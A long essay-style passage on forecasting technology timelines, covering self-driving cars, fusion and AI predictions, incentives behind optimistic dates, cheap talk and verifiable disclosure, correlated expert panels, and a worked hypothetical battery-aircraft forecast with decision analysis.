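Musk's record on self-driving cars is much worse than anything in Todd's review. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus notes that Musk later moved the date to 2026. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small part of Austin with an employee monitoring each car, and its fleet was still tiny in early 2026.

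Google's forecast was closer, though also too optimistic. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use a self-driving car within five years. It took eight. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and it now provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

Private fusion companies' schedules have slipped less so far, partly because their most ambitious target dates have not arrived yet. Helion, a company near Seattle, said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity (producing more than it used) in 2024. Polaris only began operating around the end of that year. In February 2026 Helion announced that it had heated the fuel to 150 million degrees Celsius, but it did not claim net electricity. It has contracted to supply Microsoft with fusion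 power from 2028, and it is too early to judge that date. Altman put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021, so he has backed optimistic dates in both industries.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spinoff, said in 2021 that its SPARC reactor would run in 2025. By January 2026 it was installing the reactor's magnets and expected to switch it on in 2027. The company had nearly met an earlier target. In 2018 it planned to develop a new kind of superconducting magnet in about three years, and it tested one successfully in September 2021. It could build and test that magnet in a laboratory, but the reactor needs a building, a supply chain and 18 such magnets that work together.

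Both AI and fusion have had measured trends to extrapolate, so trends alone don't explain the difference between these fields. From the late 1960s to the 1990s, fusion researchers doubled the "triple product" (the fuel's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat) about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. Then progress nearly stopped, because the next step required a machine that would cost billions and take decades to build. A trend in performance continues only while people can afford the next trial. AI companies release several models a year and can correct a mistake in the next one. If a design has four serious flaws and each test reveals one, a team that tests monthly finds them all in four months, while a team that rebuilds a reactor every three years needs twelve years.

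Self-driving cars don't fit this explanation neatly, since engineers can update their software every week. They were hard to build because they had to be so reliable. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration without a mistake 98% of the time, and the audience will think the problem is nearly solved. If the acceptable rate is one every million miles, engineers still have to halve the error rate ten times, which takes five years at two halvings a year.

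Proving that a car is safe enough takes time as well. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Developers of language models have avoided most of this burden because customers can throw away a bad answer. Developers of AI agents that act without supervision may not be able to avoid it, which is a reason to trust leaders' predicted dates for such agents less than their dates for benchmarks.

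### Why builders' dates run early

People with a stake in a forecast can be too optimistic without being dishonest. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to forecast a project from their plan for it and neglect how long similar projects have taken. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56. The students had no investors to impress, and public fusion programmes, which have no shareholders, have also missed their dates.

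Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. An outsider who knows less about the work can therefore predict the completion date more accurately, at least for projects that resemble earlier ones.

Fundraising can make honest errors worse by selecting for optimistic estimates. Suppose five equally able teams want to build the same reactor, which will take ten years. They honestly estimate 5, 7, 10, 13 and 15 years, so their average is right. If investors fund the two teams with the shortest estimates, the public will hear from companies that expect to finish in 5 and 7 years, and those companies will be four years late on average.

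Executives also have financial incentives to exaggerate. Seven weeks after Musk's interview about superhuman AI, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. An investor who believed AI would take 30 years would be unlikely to have invested that much, though the timing doesn't prove that Musk exaggerated his forecast. Marcus argues that chief executives have learned that they face no penalty for such promises, and points to Tesla's share price, at nearly 400 times earnings per share. A 1995 US law also shields listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that carry suitable warnings.

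Sociologists have a less cynical account. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente studied how engineers' promises turn into obligations. Researchers announce that something will be possible, and funders and rivals plan around the announcement. Nobody can then risk falling behind, so the promise becomes a requirement that the engineers have to meet. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review of this work by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, describes expectations as "performative" because they help to bring about what they describe. Moore's law is the standard example. Chip makers drew up shared plans on the assumption that it would continue, and their suppliers built the equipment to match.

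If that is right, a leader's forecast is partly a bid for the resources that would make it true, and its accuracy depends on what money can buy. AI companies used investors' money to buy computing power, which reliably produced better models. That may largely explain why AI leaders have looked like good forecasters. Money can't make a reactor's concrete set ten times faster, and it hasn't eliminated self-driving cars' rare errors on schedule. If investors lose faith and withdraw their money, a forecast that would have come true with funding fails.

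Borup and colleagues add that researchers are often less certain about their work than people slightly further from it, such as managers and investors, who hear the results without seeing how fragile they are. A chief executive may therefore announce a bolder date than the company's engineers privately expect.

### What sceptics and academics have at stake

Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' forecasts, is a psychologist who has argued for decades, including in books, that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He also publishes a popular newsletter and has founded two AI companies. If language models alone lead to AGI, the central argument of his career would be wrong. Anyone who discounts Altman's forecasts because of his shareholdings should also discount Marcus's because of his interests, though these interests don't make either man wrong.

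Marcus's clearest disagreement with an interested party was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, an early investor in Anthropic, forecast that AI would succeed in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The proofs of 2026 showed that Schmidt was right, but a listener could not have known that from the two men's interests alone.

Marcus also correctly predicted, at the start of 2025, that AGI would not arrive that year, and named Musk as someone who thought otherwise. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, includes a similar one from the technology writer Daniel Jeffries, that AI won't do "any job a human can do" within a year or two. Marcus deserves little credit for being right, because at the LEAP panel's implied hazard of 1.7% a year, someone who says every January that AGI won't come that year will be right about 98% of the time. By the same arithmetic,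 Musk's prediction was bold, and he would have deserved a lot of credit if it had come true.

A better test of Marcus's accuracy is his May 2022 list of five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. He offered to bet Musk $100,000 on it. The list includes working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check. In 2026, AI came close to doing the proof task, although Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's code and paper don't match, which shows how translation can still fail. The cooking prediction looks likely to hold for longer. These predictions can be scored, so Marcus took a risk that he rightly accuses most chief executives of avoiding.

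Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing award with Hinton in 2018, is an even clearer case of a sceptic with a stake in the answer. He forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away, and the Ledger lists that forecast as still open. He thinks language models can't get there, and since leaving Meta he has run a company, AMI Labs, that raised about $1 billion to build an alternative. In January 2022 he said text could never teach a model that pushing a table also moves an object on it. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year.

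Most academics have no company to promote, but they do have reputations to protect. An academic who predicts a breakthrough within five years will look foolish if it fails to appear, while one who predicts it in fifty years will probably be retired or dead before the deadline passes. If the breakthrough comes early, most colleagues will have been wrong too. John Maynard Keynes described the same pressure on investors in 1936: "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." Academics can also have a professional interest in a problem staying difficult, because it is hard to justify a ten-year grant to study something a machine will solve next year.

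It is hard to measure how much the fear of looking foolish affects forecasts. The AI Impacts surveys don't attribute answers to named people, so nobody risks ridicule by giving an early date, yet the 2022 respondents still predicted several milestones years too late. Fear can't fully explain that error. It may have more effect on what experts say in public, where each of them hears the others being cautious and takes that caution as evidence.

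Few studies directly compare industry's forecasts with academia's. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AI predictions can't settle the question because of the spreadsheet error in its labels. When AI Impacts regrouped the same predictions, people who worked specifically on general intelligence expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. The difference may be due to bias, inside knowledge, or the tendency of people who think a goal is remote to work on something else.

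The data on energy forecasts are somewhat better. Gregory Nemet, Laura Diaz Anadon and Elena Verdolini (2017) pooled 16 surveys in which 169 experts forecast the cost of five technologies in 2030. Experts from companies generally gave narrower ranges than academics and government researchers did, though the pattern varied by technology. Narrower ranges are a fault whether the central estimate is optimistic or pessimistic, because experts in most fields already give ranges that are too narrow.

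People with no stake have also been wrong. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no AI company, rival research programme or academic reputation in the field to protect, yet they underestimated AI progress even more than the specialists did.

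## How should a forecaster combine a cautious consensus with optimistic claims?

Experts with no financial stake in a technology and executives with a large one have both made bad forecasts, so a forecaster should work out how far each source should move the estimate rather than listen to only one. This section uses a hypothetical example, a battery light enough to power a 100-seat airliner for 1,000 kilometres, and all the figures about it are made up.

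### What a claim is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a battery cell good enough for the job exists, and then the chief executive of a start-up says that its new cell is good enough. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster estimates a 90% chance that the executive would say this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, because the company is raising money and executives tend to believe in their own products. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 14%.

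Suppose the company instead sends its cells to independent laboratories, which confirm the result. A company with a working cell might keep it secret or not have finished testing it, so the forecaster puts the chance of seeing such a confirmation at 50% if the cell works. If it doesn't, several laboratories would have to make the same mistake, so the forecaster puts the chance at 1%. The confirmation is therefore 50 times as likely if the cell works, which raises the estimated probability that it works to 85%.

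The same numbers show what the forecaster should conclude if neither thing happens:

| Observation | Chance if the cell works | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive says it works | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| The executive doesn't say so | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Laboratories confirm it | 50% | 1% | 50 | 85% |
| No laboratory confirms it | 50% | 99% | 0.51 | 5% |

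The executive's claim raises the probability by four percentage points, but the absence of such a claim would lower it by seven. People expect executives to praise their products, so it is more informative when they don't. For the same reason, a company's admission of a delay deserves more weight than its original target date.

The 85% estimate depends heavily on the 1% chance of a false confirmation. If that chance were 5%, the ratio would be 10 and the estimate only 53%. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort estimating how often this kind of evidence appears for false claims. A machine-checked proof is almost never wrong once people have confirmed that the code states the right theorem, so forecasters can believe it even if it comes from a company's employee.

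A claimant's stake in the answer lowers the likelihood ratio, but rarely all the way to 1. Insiders see results months before anyone else, and a forecaster who ignored every AI company leader would have missed some of the best recent forecasts. The ratio can also fall below 1. If companies with a good cell usually stay quiet until they have filed their patents, a public announcement is mild evidence that the company doesn't have one.

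### Why talk is cheap

The two ratios differ because the executive risks very little by making a false boast, while a false test result is hard to produce. Economists have worked out what a listener can learn in each situation.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver knows that their interests differ. The paper shows that the sender can't credibly report the exact truth and can at most indicate which of several broad ranges it lies in.

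A standard version of their model shows why. Suppose an investor thinks a technology's readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and wants to match the investment to it. The executive knows the true figure but wants the investor to act as if it were ten points higher. If the investor believed exact reports, an executive whose technology was at 50 would report 60. The investor would learn to subtract ten, the executive would start to report 70, and soon the reports would carry no information.

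Two vague messages can be credible, "below 30" and "above 30". An investor who hears the first assumes the middle of that range, 15, and one who hears the second assumes 65. An executive at 30 would like the investor to act on 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Executives below 30 do better with the low message and those above 30 with the high one, so both groups tell the truth. If the executive wanted only two extra points, five ranges would be possible. If the executive wanted 25 or more, no message would be credible.

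A company that wants as much money as it can get has a reason to announce an early date, whatever the true date is. When it announces a battery for 2032, listeners learn at most that the project isn't hopeless. The company has much less reason to exaggerate to its own suppliers, since it pays for equipment that arrives before it is needed. The delivery date in its factory orders is therefore better evidence than the date in its press release.

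### Facts that a company can hide but not fake

Test results are different because outsiders can check them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. Suppose five start-ups have tested their cells and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers know every company has a score. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish. Buyers then assume an average of 2 for the silent companies, so the company with 3 publishes, followed by the company with 2, while the company with 1 has nothing to gain by publishing.

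A buyer with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. This works only if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell that the salesman is holding something back. A start-up may not have run the test yet, or may be protecting a trade secret. Some of the best performers also feel no need to prove themselves. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study which found that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants somewhat below them disclose theirs to stand out from the rest. Silence should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate, as it does in the table, but seldom to the worst possible value.

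Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This matters for any demonstration that a company selects itself. Suppose a company releases three videos of a robot assembling a battery without a mistake. If it made only three attempts, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would have a 73% chance of producing this result, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 0.1% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 729. If the company made 100 attempts and kept the best three, either robot would almost certainly have at least three successes, so the ratio is about 1.

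One valid proof settles a mathematical problem, however many attempts it took, but the number of attempts helps a forecaster judge whether an AI system will solve other problems. A system that found a proof on its second attempt is more likely to solve them than one that needed a million.

### Claims that cost something

A claim is more convincing if someone who didn't believe it would lose something by making it. Milgrom mentions the economist Michael Spence's analysis of education, which applies this idea. If study is easier for talented people, a degree can show employers that someone is talented even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

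A penalty clause can also make a company's forecast stronger evidence. Suppose the battery start-up promises to pay an airline $50 million if it fails to deliver by 2032. Managers who privately put their chance of success at 90% expect the clause to cost $5 million on average, while those who put it at 20% expect it to cost $40 million. If 30% of companies with a working cell would sign such a contract and 5% of the others would, the likelihood ratio is 6, and signing raises a 10% estimate that the company has a working cell to 40%. Helion's contract to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028 is stronger evidence than a press release to the extent that Helion would have to pay for being late.

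A stake in a claim is good evidence that the speaker believes it only if the stake is large compared with what the speaker gains from being believed. A public bet of $100,000 is some evidence of a professor's beliefs, but little evidence of the beliefs of someone whose company can raise billions of dollars on the strength of the same claim. An executive's own investment shows that the executive believed in the technology when buying the shares, but owning them is then a reason to promote it.

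*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that lying without penalty and fully verifiable disclosure are two ends of a continuum. Most real forecasts fall somewhere between them. A company that lies about an existing product may face lawsuits and angry customers, but one that gives a hopeful date for a future product risks much less. A forecaster should therefore separate what a company says it has already done from what it says it will do, even when both appear in the same announcement.

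### How many experts is a consensus worth?

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something the others don't. If ten chief executives each endorsed the new battery cell, and a forecaster multiplied ten ratios of 1.5, the result would be about 58, and the endorsements would count for more than the laboratory tests. That would be a mistake, because the executives have similar incentives and follow the same news. Surveys of experts have the same problem, but it is harder to see.

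Suppose that each expert's error has a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the truth, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The sum of *n* experts' errors then has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r, because each of the *n* errors contributes 1 and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r*. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

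r + (1 − r)/n

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't. With *r* at 0.3, the 1,580 people who answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey leave a variance of 0.3004. An average of 3.3 fully independent experts would do equally well. The table gives the equivalent number of independent experts for other cases:

| Size of panel | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
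| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived upper limits on how much a forecaster can learn from dependent sources, and described them as "remarkably low" (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*).

The value of 0.3 for *r* is an assumption, because no one can measure *r* for AGI forecasts until the outcome is known. Data from other fields suggest it is reasonable. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) looked at panels of experts answering questions with known answers, and recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight specialists in how radioactive material disperses, and 0.32 among five property investment managers. All eight specialists missed on the same side on 10 of their 23 questions. Independent experts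 with the same individual tendencies would be expected to do that on fewer than one question.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels they tested, which they thought was less dependence than many people would have expected. But most of the panels where they couldn't reject it had answered few questions, and a test based on few questions can easily miss a correlation.

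A consensus with a low equivalent number can still be right. Even with *r* at 0.3, the average of a large panel has a typical error 45% smaller than one expert's. But the size of the survey offers little reassurance, so the forecaster should look for different kinds of evidence. Adding a million panelists like the existing ones would leave the variance at 0.30. Adding one outsider who is as accurate as any single panelist, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would cut it to 0.23 if the forecaster gave that person 23% of the weight. Companies may not be such outsiders. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI laboratories and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors.

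### Herding

Experts' public forecasts can be more alike than their private beliefs. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show how managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, able managers tend to agree because they all see the truth, while poor managers see only noise. A manager who agrees with the others therefore looks able, and one who is wrong along with everyone else can blame bad luck.

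Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen later showed, in a comment on the paper, that herding doesn't depend on able managers' tendency to agree, except in special cases of the model. So a forecaster can't rule out herding just because a field's best experts work from different information. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which tests a related model on stock analysts, predicts that experts with strong reputations herd less, because they trust their own judgment more and can survive a mistake. If so, a well-regarded expert who disagrees with colleagues may be giving a more honest opinion than a junior one who agrees with them.

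Herding also makes a panel look more certain than it should. If each expert's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, the expected variance of the answers around the panel's average is 1 − *r*. When *r* is 0.9, the answers are only about a third as spread out as the experts' true errors, and averaging them removes almost none of the error. So a narrow range of answers may mean that the experts know a lot, or that they have been listening to each other.

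The usual way to keep forecasters from influencing each other is to collect their forecasts privately before any discussion, as the AI Impacts surveys do, but this doesn't help when respondents have already formed their opinions by reading each other's papers.

### Weighting experts by their test results

The variance formula treats all experts as equally accurate, which they aren't. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which weights experts by performance. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains how it works. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers are known to the organisers but not to them. They give ranges rather than single numbers, and receive one score for calibration and another for informativeness, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. Each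 expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) adds that an expert who performs badly enough gets no weight.

In a simplified example, three experts give 90% ranges for 20 seed questions. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would capture so few of the true answers, or fewer:

| Expert | True answers captured | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
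|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide ranges | 18 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 39% |
| B, narrower ranges | 17 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 61% |
| C, very narrow ranges | 8 | almost 0 | 3.0 | almost 0 | 0% |

B's ranges capture one fewer answer than A's but are much more useful, so B gets more weight. C sounds the most precise but gets no weight. Experts like C are common. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015.

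At first sight, performance weighting has an excellent record. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. A later review, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that they did so in all but one of the 33 applications it covered.

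However, these comparisons tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, which could make the weights look better than they were. The first comparison also used the method's own scoring formula. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the advantage would survive on new questions, and whether experts who want more weight have an incentive to report their honest beliefs. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue Clemen had raised.

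A direct test is rarely possible, because people consult experts about quantities that nobody can observe in time. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes how researchers have instead split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke conclude that performance weights are more accurate and more informative overall. Cooke has a stake in this result because he invented the method, but he has published the data and other researchers have reanalysed them.

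Weighting panel members by performance probably helps most when some of them are very unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models and found that a simple average was competitive when every model was strong, but fragile when the group included unreliable ones.

More elaborate corrections can make forecasts worse. Kallen and Cooke also tried a method that explicitly models the correlation between experts. On the radioactivity panel, its combined ranges were so narrow that its calibration score was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights and 0.36 for performance weights. For the property managers, its calibration score was 0.02, compared with 0.12 for equal weights, although its narrower ranges gave it a slightly higher combined score. Its poor calibration in both cases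 is a good reason to prefer a simple average unless a forecaster has strong evidence for something better, though two cases are too few to rule the method out.

Good seed questions are hard to find for long-range forecasts. Forecasters can answer questions about next year's AI benchmarks, but in the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk. Related seed questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. Sarma and colleagues say that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

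### One forecast from start to finish

In the battery example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants the probability that a battery able to power a 100-seat airliner for 1,000 kilometres will be on sale by the end of 2035. The forecaster first writes the question down this precisely, because otherwise the sources may be answering different questions, and then collects four estimates.

- **Consensus: 8%.** This is the average answer from a survey of battery scientists.
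- **Trend: 25%.** The battery must store 60% more energy per kilogram than today's best. Over the past 20 years the figure has risen by an average of 4% a year, with a typical random shock of 4.5%. Continuing the trend for nine years gives a central forecast of a 42% rise, which isn't enough. But Farmer and Lafond's error formula makes the uncertainty wide enough to leave about a 25% chance of reaching 60%.
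- **Company claim: 60%.** The start-up's chief executive gives this as the company's own chance of success.
- **Base rate: 12%.** The forecaster finds 25 past energy projects that were at a similar stage, of which three succeeded within nine years. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The forecaster gives these sources weights of 60%, 25%, 5% and 10%, and adds up the results:

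0.60 × 8% + 0.25 × 25% + 0.05 × 60% + 0.10 × 12% = 15.25%

The combined forecast is about 15%, nearly twice the consensus. The trend contributes just over six percentage points, the consensus just under five, and the company three.

No formula produced those weights. The consensus gets the most because the scientists know about safety, manufacturing and other obstacles that the trend leaves out. The trend gets a quarter because simple extrapolation has often matched or beaten expert judgment, both in the 2022 tournament and in studies of energy costs. On that record alone it could deserve more. The company gets little because its forecast is cheap talk, and the base rate gets little because it comes from so few cases. Another careful person might choose quite different numbers, so the forecaster should check how much the answer changes:

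| Weights | Forecast |
|---|---|
| As chosen | 15% |
| No weight on the company, others scaled up | 13% |
| 15% on the company, others scaled down | 20% |
| 30% on the company, others scaled down | 27% |
| 50% on the trend, 35% on the consensus | 20% |
| No weight on the trend, 85% on the consensus | 11% |
| 30% on the base rate, 40% on the consensus | 16% |
| Equal weights | 26% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the company's weight, even though that weight is the smallest. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the consensus to the company raises the forecast by 5.2 points, because their estimates are so far apart. Moving the same weight to the trend adds 1.7 points, and moving it to the base rate adds 0.4. The company's weight is therefore worth rechecking, but it isn't worth debating whether the base rate deserves 10% or 20%.

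The likelihood ratio can be used to check the weight given to the company's claim. Without the company, the forecast is 12.9%. Giving the claim a weight of 5% raises the forecast to 15.25%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the forecaster believes the ratio is 1.5, as in the first example, the forecast should be about 18% and the company's weight about 11%. Either answer is defensible, but a forecaster who gives the company a weight of 30% is treating its claim as evidence with a ratio of 2.5, and should be able to explain why the executive would be 2.5 times as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false.

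The result also depends on how the forecaster combines the estimates. The geometric mean of the odds, which Adamczewski discusses, gives 13% here. A weighted median gives 8%, because the consensus has more than half the weight and the median ignores the other estimates. That is often an advantage in a survey of many people, but here it discards three of the four kinds of evidence.

Averaging also fails to combine the strength of separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each will say 25%, so the average is 25%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the ratios and reach 50%. Averaging therefore suits sources that mostly share the same information, as experts, trends and companies in one field do. If independent laboratories later confirm the start-up's cell, the forecaster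 should update on that confirmation rather than average it in as a fifth opinion. If such a confirmation is ten times as likely when the battery will arrive by 2035 as when it won't, the forecast should rise from 15% to 64%.

Some double counting remains in any case. The scientists in the survey know the trend and have probably heard the company's claim, so part of their 8% may already reflect both. The forecaster could reduce the double counting by asking them what they would have said without the announcement, though such questions are hard to answer. It is more honest to report the forecast as "about 15%, and between 11% and 27% with other reasonable weights" than to give a more precise figure.

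### Preparing for an early arrival

A range that wide may still be good enough for a decision. Suppose an airport would need a much larger electricity supply to charge the new aircraft. The upgrade costs $20 million and takes eight years. If the aircraft arrive by 2035 and the airport isn't ready, it will lose $200 million in traffic to its rivals. Ignoring any other benefits, the upgrade is worth its cost if the chance of arrival by 2035 is above 20/200, or 10%.

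Every forecast in the table of weights is above 10%, so the airport should start the work whichever weights it uses. If it had relied on the consensus alone, at 8%, it would have waited. If the work cost $100 million, the airport would need a 50% chance to justify it, and all the forecasts are well below that. The choice of weights changes the decision only if the work costs between about $22 million and $54 million.

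This calculation doesn't use the median year. If the 15% chance by 2035 reflects a constant hazard rate of about 1.8% a year, the median year is around 2064. An airport that planned to be ready by then would have a 50% chance of being too late. Planning for the median would make sense only if being a year early were as bad as being a year late, and for most preparations one is much worse than the other.

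Sarma and colleagues present the cases for and against preparing for early AGI. Dangerous systems without safeguards could do severe damage, and expertise and testing facilities would still be useful if they were built too soon. But money spent on speculative threats isn't available for present ones, and hasty regulation can protect large companies from competitors and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. The argument for preparing can also justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for measures that would be worthwhile on either a short or a long timeline, although for security they advise planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

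It often helps to buy time instead of the full preparation. If the airport can spend $3 million now on land and permits, and so shorten the remaining work from eight years to four, it can wait until the end of 2031 to decide on the rest. By then it will know much more. To make use of the delay, it should decide now which events would change its mind, and estimate how likely each would be if the battery were on course for 2035 and if it were not:

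| Event by the end of 2029 | Chance if on course | Chance if not | 15% becomes, if it happens | 15% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratories confirm the cell | 70% | 10% | 56% | 6% |
| The start-up signs a contract with a heavy penalty | 40% | 10% | 42% | 11% |
| The start-up raises another $500 million | 80% | 60% | 19% | 8% |

The laboratory result is the best trigger because it would move the forecast a long way in either direction. The funding round deserves the least attention, even though the press would cover it most. Writing down the numbers in advance makes it harder for an optimistic or sceptical planner to explain away an inconvenient result.

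For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signs: systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind long timelines. But Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to these signs. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing a dramatic change in policy, and people tend to dispute what a threshold means as soon as a system crosses it. When a sign appears, planners should therefore recalculate the forecast and decide again.

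A warning also has to come early enough to act on. If the airport hadn't bought the land and permits, a laboratory result at the end of 2029 would leave it unprepared until the end of 2037. Encryption poses the same problem in reality. Organisations take a long time to replace it, and someone can record secret messages today and decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists, so waiting for the first public demonstration of such a machine would be too late.
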